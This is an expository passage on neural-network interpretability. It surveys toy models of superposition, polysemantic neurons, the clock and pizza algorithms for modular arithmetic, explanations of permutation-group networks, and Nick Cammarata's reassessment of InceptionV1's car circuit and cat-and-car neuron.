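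To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues needed a hidden layer with a ReLU, so they first added one to the storage model, with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron had one meaning. When they were present at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. But storing a list does not require a ReLU, and when possible, training shifted the neurons into the range where a ReLU changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as a serious weakness and turned to a task that requires a ReLU.

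The task was to compute the absolute value of every feature. The textbook algorithm takes two neurons per feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network computed h = ReLU(W₁x) and then y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b), using separate weights to read the input and write the output. With three features and six neurons, training found the textbook algorithm, up to a rescaling of the weights. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none shared a neuron. Each feature was 20% less important than the one before. The authors judged how many features each neuron served by eye from plots of the weights.

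| Chance that a feature is present | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 1 or 0.3 | Each serves one feature |
| 0.1 | A few serve a second feature slightly |
| 0.03 | A small number serve many features of low importance |
| 0.01 or 0.003 | More neurons are shared, among more features |
| 0.001 | All serve many features |

The task, the number of neurons and the importances were the same in every row, so the rarity of the features caused the sharing. The computation also has parts that are hard to name, even though its purpose and simplest algorithm were known beforehand.

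In a network with only a little sharing, one neuron handles two features, u and v. It computes A = ReLU(2u − ½v) and adds ½A to the output for |u| and 2A to the output for |v|. If only u is present, at strength 1, A is 2. The output for |u| correctly receives 1, but the output for |v| receives 4 when it should be 0. If only v is present, at −1, A is ½. The output for |v| correctly receives 1, but the output for |u| receives an unwanted ¼. Equal weights would have produced an unwanted 1 in both cases, so the uneven weights reduce the error in |u| but increase the error in |v|.

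A second neuron corrects the error in the output for |v|. It fires when u is positive and has a strong negative weight to that output. If it contributes −5 (an illustrative value), the total is 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into 0. The correction fails when u is 1 and v is −1. A is then 2.5, so the output for |v| is 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1. This seldom happens if features are rare. A few other weights did not fit the pattern, and the authors believed they made small adjustments to the constants.

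Both neurons would mislead someone who had only their activations. Neuron A reaches 2 for u but never exceeds ½ for v alone, so its strongest examples all suggest "u is positive", although the network also relies on it for v. The second neuron does detect that u is positive, but the network uses it to remove an error from |v|. Nothing in the data connects u with v, so the subject matter cannot explain why the network connects them.

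Elhage and colleagues noticed that many neurons in the intermediate rows had one main feature and several weaker ones. They compared this with language models, where a neuron's strongest activations often suggest one meaning and its weaker activations suggest a mixture. The resemblance fits their explanation, but other causes could produce it.

### Shared neurons by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Their model resembles the 2022 storage model, but it has at least as many neurons as features, and a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights pushes each feature onto a single neuron. Until feature i is fully represented, each of its weights grows at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w, where w is the weight's size, while the penalty shrinks it at a constant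 rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, so the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature usually ends up representing it.

Two features can start out with the same winner. With n features and m neurons, this happens to any given pair with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/2m. In half of them the two weights have the same sign, and the resulting interference drives one of the features away. In the other half the signs are opposite. The neuron is then positive for one feature and negative for the other, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, and nothing separates the two. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

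n²/4m.

For 256 features, this formula gives an expected 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks across this range of sizes followed the formula well. The expected number drops below one only when a layer has more than 16,384 neurons, 64 times the number of features.

The result depends on training data in which each input contained only one feature. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron cancel when they occur together, so if this happened often enough, training to reduce the loss would separate them. Most unrelated features of real text rarely occur together, but how rarely they must do so for the result to hold has not yet been measured. The hidden layer also has no ReLU, which allows one neuron to be positive for one feature and negative for another. This kind of collision could not occur in the same form in a language model with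 ordinary ReLU neurons, but it could in the many recent models whose neurons can be strongly negative.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a small model in which 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 functions, each the ReLU of one sparse input. If each neuron computed only one function, the network would compute 50 of them perfectly and the other 50 not at all, for an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. The trained network had a lower average loss.

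The mixing of inputs that *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* identifies as the source of this advantage came from the way the inputs entered the network. The model placed the 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. A bypass carried the inputs around the neurons to the output, and because of the overlaps each output picked up a little of the other inputs. The neurons had to correct for this leak, so their actual task was

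y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs. Most of what each neuron read and wrote lay in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. The network had beaten the obvious solution by fitting the strongest half of the mixing.

Several tests support this. The advantage vanished when M was set to zero. A network trained with the mixing and then trained further without it immediately fell back to the obvious solution, so the mixing did more than help training find a better method. Random matrices in place of M also produced the advantage, which grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03. Weights constructed from M alone also beat the obvious solution but did not match the trained network, so part of the trained network's mechanism remains unexplained.

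In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the bypass and changed the loss in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. The network still computed half the functions and ignored the others when trained with the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. For example, one error of 1 and four errors of ½ have the same total when squared, but their fourth powers total 1 and ¼ respectively. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

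In the new solution, each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To check that the sets identify the features, the authors took the activations produced by one feature and moved them onto the neurons of another with a set of the same size. In every case, the strongest output was the second feature's. Three numbers and the list of sets describe a network whose loss is only 1.13 times that of the trained one. A network that computes half the functions and ignores the rest has a loss 28 times as high. Overlapping sets still cause interference, which the network limits by making every output about 19% too small.

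This is close to a full account of the circuit, but the neurons still have no names beyond a list of a dozen unrelated inputs. However, the sharing of neurons between inputs depended on the loss function. Elhage and colleagues had obtained shared neurons with squared error, probably because their network, unlike this one, had a ReLU on its output that removed negative interference. Language models are trained with cross-entropy instead, which penalises a low probability for the correct next token, so neither result carries over to them directly.

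### Reading codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on logical formulas and looked for the formulas in the weights. One network had 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, such as 3 with 11 and 9 with 13, and the network was trained to detect whether both inputs in any pair were true.

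The raw weights looked like noise until the authors placed paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons that raise the output. The two columns of each pair were then almost identical. Inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and each of those neurons computes a version of ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − c), which is positive only if both inputs are true. The authors call these neurons the code of the pair. The code for inputs 9 and 13 is neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, so the two pairs share neurons 0 and 6.

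Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, and alone it cannot distinguish a correct pair from some incorrect ones. For example, inputs 3 and 4 both activate it but do not form a pair. The network still gets the answer right because inputs 3 and 4 share only two of these neurons, while inputs 3 and 11, a correct pair, share six. Other neurons lower the output when they detect only half of a pair, and one of them, neuron 3, offsets the false signal from inputs 3 and 4.

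A simple procedure recovers the formula without running the network. It pairs each input with the other input whose weights correlate most strongly with its own, ignoring signs. Across many sizes and random formulas, this was almost always right for networks that had seen enough data to learn their formula. The procedure works only because the researcher knows in advance that the formula consists of pairs. Without that knowledge, neuron 4 would be hard to interpret because its description has four parts.

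The network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so it could have given each pair its own neuron. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that it didn't because far more sets of weights solve the task with overlapping codes than with separate neurons, so training is more likely to find an overlapping solution. This would make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough of them, as chance collisions do, but the cause would be the number of available solutions rather than an accident at the start of training.

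A shortage of room for code neurons did matter in harder formulas, made up of groups of four inputs that all had to be true. For 32 inputs, the authors calculated that a layer of j neurons has room for about 2j/k code neurons per group when there are k groups. The networks began making errors when there were as many groups as neurons, which left room for about two code neurons per group. They did not learn another method beyond that point. These networks shared neurons heavily but did not compute more features than they had neurons, although this is theoretically possible for some tasks.

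### From chosen features to unknown ones

Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of their models because they had put the features in, but they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In their models, whether features share neurons depends on how rare and how important the features are, and nobody knows how rarity or importance is distributed across the features of a language model. Some properties of text, such as its language, are present at every token, while others, such as a mention of a minor public figure, may occur less than once in a million tokens. The absolute-value network went from no sharing to complete sharing as the probability that a feature was present fell from 0.3 to 0.001, so a language model has features on both sides of this change, in unknown proportions.

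The experimenters also chose settings that would produce interesting behavior. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, for example, changed the loss until features shared neurons. This is a sound way to find a cause, but the number of toy models with shared neurons is not evidence of how common such neurons are elsewhere. The list of true features is also less certain than it seems. When two correlated features a and b merge into (a + b)/√2, the network represents only their sum, even though the experimenter knows them as separate features.

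If the features stayed the same, changing the width of a layer would help distinguish some of the reasons features share neurons. Sharing that happens by chance should halve each time the number of neurons doubles, while sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should disappear once there are enough for each feature to have its own. But in a language model, a wider layer may learn more features, and without a list of them nobody can tell whether the shortage has ended.

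## Small networks whose whole algorithm has been worked out

Researchers chose the features in the experiments with artificial data, but a network that learns arithmetic has to find its own. Researchers know the arithmetic task completely, so they can check a proposed algorithm on every possible input. Several teams have worked out such networks almost completely. The parts they found include waves and sets of permutations, and they still disagree about which description is right for some networks.

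### Addition around a circle

Modular addition starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, so for p = 7 the sum 5 + 4 is 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this for p = 113. It had one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, which it first memorised. After about 10,000 passes through these pairs, it fairly suddenly began to get the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

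The algorithm found in the weights places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on a circle. Let w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is the whole number of times these numbers go round the circle.

1. The embedding, the table that gives each input its starting vector, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the position of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
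3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc), and add up the results for all the frequencies.

The correct answer gets the highest score because a + b − c is then a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1.

When p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart at frequency 1, so 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the position of 2. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are as follows.

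| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone and p = 113, the correct answer, 2, would score 1, and the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, would each score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another.

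### The evidence for the algorithm

The trained network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the outputs lay almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these directions and found that the cosine and sine of w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

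They then changed the network to test whether it depended on these waves. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability.

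Few circuits are backed by evidence this good. But according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it uses, so a list of its neurons and their frequencies describes only that network, not addition in general.

### One neuron's strongest examples

The 2023 account left a gap in step 2. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, it did not explain how the MLP layer produces the required waves, given that a ReLU neuron cannot simply multiply two cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a layer of simple neurons that solves the task. Each one computes

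ReLU(cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))),

and adds this activation, multiplied by cos(w(c − s − t)), to the score of each answer c. The shifts s and t are constants that differ from neuron to neuron.

Consider such a neuron for p = 113, with frequency 42, s = 20 and t = 100. Its nine strongest examples are

20 + 100, 55 + 100, 98 + 100, 20 + 22, 20 + 65, 55 + 22, 55 + 65, 98 + 22 and 98 + 65.

The numbers include odd and even, large and small ones, and the answers are 7, 42, 85, 42, 85, 77, 7, 7 and 50. Someone who saw only this list would find no common property and would probably call the neuron polysemantic, even though the formula above gives its exact activation for every pair.

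The numbers are neighbours on the circle for frequency 42. Multiplying each by 42 and keeping the remainder after division by 113 turns 98, 20 and 55 into 48, 49 and 50, and turns 65, 100 and 22 into 18, 19 and 20. With these labels, the neuron fires most strongly when the first number is near 49 and the second is near 19.

The neuron's effect on the output looks just as arbitrary in the old labels. It raises the score of 7 most, followed by 42 and 85. For 98 + 65, where the correct answer is 50, it raises the score of 7 slightly more than that of 50, and the other neurons correct this. Averaged over all shifts, a neuron contributes 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, times cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as such neurons are added. *Modular addition without black-boxes*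 similarly describes the MLP layers of trained networks as doing numerical integration, which approximates an integral from many samples. The whole group of neurons therefore represents the wave cos(w(a + b)), and each neuron supplies one sample.

### A different relabelling for multiplication

Modular multiplication needs a less obvious relabelling than multiplying by 42, which anyone who looks for waves will find. Earlier researchers looked for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication and reported that they used all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at a single frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by their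 discrete logarithms, 496 of them did.

A discrete logarithm is an exponent in modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so each number from 1 to 6 has its own exponent. Multiplying 5 = 3⁵ by 4 = 3⁴ adds the exponents to give 9, which wraps around at 6 to 3. The product is 3³ = 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Multiplication thus becomes modular addition, and the network can use the circle algorithm on the exponents. Nguyen found the same mechanism for ten primes, and for about 80% of the random starts at p = 113.

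Whether someone can name these variables depends on which concepts they already know. The network for 113 used waves with frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 over an exponent that wraps around at 112. The wave with frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1, so it separates even exponents from odd ones. Numbers with even exponents are the perfect squares modulo 113, which number theorists have long called quadratic residues. The wave with frequency 47 has no such name, although the network computes it in the same way.

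### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with the same circles in their embeddings can add in different ways. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how freely the attention weights could depend on the input. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, and it needs multiplication, which attention can supply. Networks whose attention was held constant tended to learn a different algorithm, called the pizza.

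The pizza algorithm averages the positions of a and b. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle at half the angle w(a + b), so pairs with the same sum lie on the same line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network needs absolute values, which two ReLUs can compute. For example,

½|cos(wa) + cos(wb)| − ½|sin(wa) + sin(wb)| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)).

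The score for c is then approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The clock's score is the same but without the first factor. In the example with p = 7 and frequency 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. The other two frequencies compensate, so with all three the correct answer scores 1.75 for both pairs, though it scores 3 for 1 + 1.

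Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a constant-attention network's embedding and compared the outputs with the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs, and the clock formula explained 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

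A researcher who looked only at the embeddings would give the features of both networks the same names and could easily assume the wrong circuit. Some networks also seemed to use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, met the paper's strict test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and the paper left most of these unexplained.

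### Permutations, matrices and cosets

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining elements that satisfies a few simple conditions. Rearranging five items and then rearranging them again is another. There are 120 such rearrangements, or permutations, and a network with one hidden layer can learn to combine any two. Researchers have given conflicting explanations of how it does this.

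Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the circle algorithm using representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the result of combining a and b. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and their entries are sines and cosines. They proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab. In their main network, which combined permutations, 119 of 128 neurons belonged to one four-dimensional representation, seven belonged to a representation that records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and two never fired. Removing the four-dimensional ρ(ab) from the activations destroyed the network's performance.

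Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no matrix multiplication beyond the even-odd case. They noticed that the input a neuron received from each permutation took only a few values. All the permutations in a coset, such as those that move item 1 to place 5, shared the same value.

One of their neurons tests whether the combined permutation is in that coset. Suppose the earlier permutation moves item 1 to place j, and the later one moves whatever is in place i to place 5. The neuron adds two inputs, which are 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for j = 1 to 5, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for i = 1 to 5. They cancel exactly when i = j, which means that item 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron fires only when the sum is positive, so item 1 is then always somewhere else. When it doesn't fire, the sum is zero or negative, and item 1 is in place 5 in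 a third of cases. A partner neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative sums.

This neuron does have a short name, "item 1 does not end up in place 5", but the inputs that activate it most strongly suggest a different one. Its activation peaks at 8 when one permutation leaves item 1 where it was and the other leaves item 5 where it was. A person looking at these inputs would probably conclude that the neuron detects items that stay in place. According to Stander and colleagues, the important distinction is whether the sum is zero, and the size of the activation means little. To test this, they replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, so that negative sums also activate the neuron. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which would be unexpected under the account based on matrix multiplication.

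Ablations had supported both explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a more demanding test. They turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights, without trying all 14,400 pairs. If the explanation leaves much of the network undetermined, the program has to use the worst case for the rest, and the guaranteed accuracy is low. The 100 networks they trained were on average 100% accurate, but the program based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every one of them.

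With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that checking every pair took. The explanation uses a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation shuffle among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. For permutations of five items, the smallest useful set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and a circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. These neurons fit the earlier descriptions by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, who had each found a real property of single neurons without fully explaining how the neurons work together.

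The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The one learned less often needs at least 100 neurons for a complete circuit, compared with 25 for the other.

For about half of the networks, the guarantee from the new explanation was also 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many departed from the explanation. They do not treat a poor guarantee as strong evidence against an explanation, because the program may set the guarantee too low. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results were in the same direction as before. The interventions are therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation. This is also a reason for caution about circuits in larger networks, where such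 guarantees are rarely available.

### One algorithm or many

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. After relabelling the numbers for each neuron, as in the example with 42, they found that first-layer neurons in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs looked alike. Each neuron fires on a run of neighbouring numbers, which they call an approximate coset. One run leaves many possible answers, but several runs at different frequencies overlap only at the correct one. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine any whole number below 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10.

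They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough at p = 113 for a 90% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by at least a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues' network had five frequencies.

This account covers more networks than the clock or the pizza because it leaves out the details in which they differ. For example, it does not predict that a pizza network will score 1 + 1 higher than 6 + 3. Whether clocks and pizzas count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail, so a researcher has to decide which level a name should describe. Networks do not even need cosines to solve modular addition. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks built from square waves, which jump between two values,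 solve it perfectly once they are wide enough.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit a network small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and found 85 parts of it that each computed XOR without the rest. On average, there were about 536 ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the activations on every input. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found several places in the network where each one matched perfectly under interventions.

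These numbers depend on a loose standard. Reading a neuron as a logic gate means sorting its activations into 0 and 1, which throws away their exact values. Requiring explanations to predict those values too would eliminate many of the candidates, but the same set of neurons could still be described through matrices or through cosets. Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that researchers do not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network.

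### How much superposition explains

Superposition explains very little of the difficulty of naming features in the modular addition network. The output depends on ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, and the network has 512 neurons to represent them. Most neurons represent only one frequency, and each frequency has dozens of neurons. The residual stream's 128 dimensions are also more than enough. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't explain why the neuron that responds most strongly to 20 + 100 and 55 + 22 is hard to name.

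Frequencies do share neurons to a limited extent. Some of the 79 neurons that did not fit a single frequency may combine several. McCracken and colleagues found weaker second frequencies in the neurons of narrow networks. These faded as the layers got wider, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons had caused them. Widening the layers did not make the main wave easier to name.

In the logic networks of Adler and colleagues, by contrast, the variables were ordinary inputs and pairs of inputs, so the difficulty came from the overlap between codes. One network still used unexpected variables. It was trained on formulas that require at least one true input in every group, but it learned to detect a group with no true inputs and reverse the result, which is logically equivalent.

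Choosing a better basis solves part of the naming problem in the arithmetic networks. It replaces hundreds of scattered neurons with ten directions, and for multiplication it turns apparent noise into a few clean waves. The resulting variables, such as cos(42 · 2π(a + b)/113), are exact and short, but they mean nothing to a reader who does not know why a network would use waves to add. The main obstacle is unfamiliarity, which a reader can overcome by learning some mathematics.

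Researchers also disagreed about how to describe the permutation networks, which had too many plausible descriptions, and more mathematics did not settle the disagreement. They had all the weights and every possible input, but still needed several attempts to find an explanation that guaranteed the accuracy of even half of the networks. They also knew the task, so they had reason to try Fourier analysis and group theory. Researchers studying a language model get no such hint from its training data about which relabelling would reveal the pattern in a neuron's examples.

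## Image networks: the car circuit and the cat-and-car neuron

Researchers who study an image classifier have no formula to check their account against, but they can look at a photograph and see what is in it. The superposition account of real networks started from two observations of InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. One was a circuit for cars, and the other was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata helped make these observations famous, but in October 2026 he argued that he and his colleagues had misread them. Much of his case is that they gave the neurons the wrong names.

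### How neurons in InceptionV1 got their names

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used three main methods to find out what a neuron detects.

Feature visualization produces a synthetic image. A program starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats this many times. The team regarded the result as causal evidence because the program added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. Dataset examples are the real photographs that activate the neuron most, which can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the synthetic image lacks. The third method is to read the weights connecting the neuron to others whose roles are already clear.

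The team had its best evidence for curve detectors in an early layer. They tested the detectors with artificial curves drawn at many angles. They also rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the detector for the next angle started. They then set weights by hand to build a replacement that behaved much like the original. Similar methods worked for a family of neurons that had puzzled the team at first. These neurons fire when there is fine detail on one side and a smooth pattern on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They were hard to name only until someone thought of this contrast.

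High-level features such as dog heads take much more work to test with artificial stimuli. There was less evidence for the car circuit and the cat-and-car neuron.

### A car detector and its dog neurons

One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view, wheels at the bottom, and a car body between them. *Zoom In* finds this arrangement directly in three grids of weights, one for each part, so the wiring matches the name "car detector". *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) treats this circuit as prototypical.

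The team expected to find another car neuron in the next layer, but the car detector instead excited a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the apparent mixing could not have happened because it was unable to tell cars from dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate. Storing cars on dog neurons would save neurons for more important things, and the network could still recover both features later as long as cars and dogs seldom appeared together.

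A small example shows what recovering the car would involve. Suppose that three neurons each detect one breed of dog, with an activation of 1 for that breed, and that a car activates all three at ½. A later neuron that computes

ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 1)

gives ½ for a car and 0 for a single dog. It would give 1 for a photograph of two dogs of different breeds, so the method works only if such photographs are rare. The three neurons then carry a fourth feature that has no neuron of its own. But this is a code for cars only if some later part of the network does a calculation of this kind.

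The cat-and-car neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, seemed to result from packing several features into one neuron. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* rejected the idea that it was detecting something cats and cars have in common, because the synthetic images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The car circuit gave a reason why a network would build such a neuron.

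Both observations were incomplete. The team had found one neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and a car circuit that appeared to pack unrelated meanings into the same neurons. It inferred that later neurons separated those meanings again.

### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a commercial interpretability company. He describes his essay as informal and as a working hypothesis, but he firmly claims in it that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

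His explanation of the cat-and-car neuron begins with a flaw in feature visualization. The program takes any route to a high activation, and ImageNet contains a great many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur can get into the image even if the neuron does not need them. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay in the Chinese technology press, Cammarata constrained the program to follow the activations that real photographs produce. He also looked at what inhibits the neuron most. He concluded that it detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the spray from a fireboat and the fronts of cars excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. (The neurons in InceptionV1 end in a ReLU, so inhibition here has to mean a negative sum before the ReLU.)

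Both the old name and the new one rest partly on feature visualization, so more such pictures are unlikely to decide between them. The tests that worked for curves would be better. If the neuron detects V shapes, a plain drawn V should excite it, and gradually rounding the point should reduce its activation. A cat's face with the fur and whiskers removed but the outline intact should still excite it, and a furry face with a round outline should not. Under the older interpretation, fur and whiskers should matter more than the outline. Anyone defending the new name also has to explain the cat legs. V shapes are common in photographs, so a list of V-shaped things that excite the neuron is convincing only alongside a count of those that don't.

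Cammarata's second correction is that the dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. According to Leiphone, he found this by using AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The neurons' synthetic images were full of dogs because ImageNet has many dog photos. These neurons respond to the front of a car for the same reason they respond to the front of a dog, and the signal then continues to later circuits for cars and for dogs.

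Cammarata writes of the supposed code that "nothing reads that combination". On this account, n₁, n₂ and n₃ in the example above all carry information about which way an object faces. A later car neuron may use that information along with other evidence of a car, but no neuron detects a car by adding the three together.

The strongest part of Cammarata's case is that he found nothing in later layers that recovers the car feature. Superposition requires such a mechanism, and dog-shaped visualizations cannot explain its absence. But this negative result depends on how thoroughly he searched. A later layer could recover a feature through many small weights, and *Zoom In* acknowledged that many small weights were not understood, even in the curve circuits. Still, the claim that the network stored cars in dog neurons needed positive evidence, and this was the only such circuit Cammarata ever saw.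 He knows of no other published example. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in an image network is mistaken, although superposition may still occur elsewhere.

Some evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 does not involve cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into features that were closer to having one meaning. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found the opposite, that an autoencoder's features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both findings can be true if they concern different neurons, but they support opposite choices about whether to replace neurons with autoencoder features.

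### Retraining the network

The late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to understand in general, not just in the car and cat cases. According to Leiphone, researchers used to think that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which made the later layers "overflow".

InceptionV1 predates the residual connection, which lets a signal bypass a layer. Without one, a layer has to pass on everything that later layers need, including information it doesn't use. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. One neuron responds to many kinds of car in a small version, while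 separate neurons respond to specific cars in a larger one.

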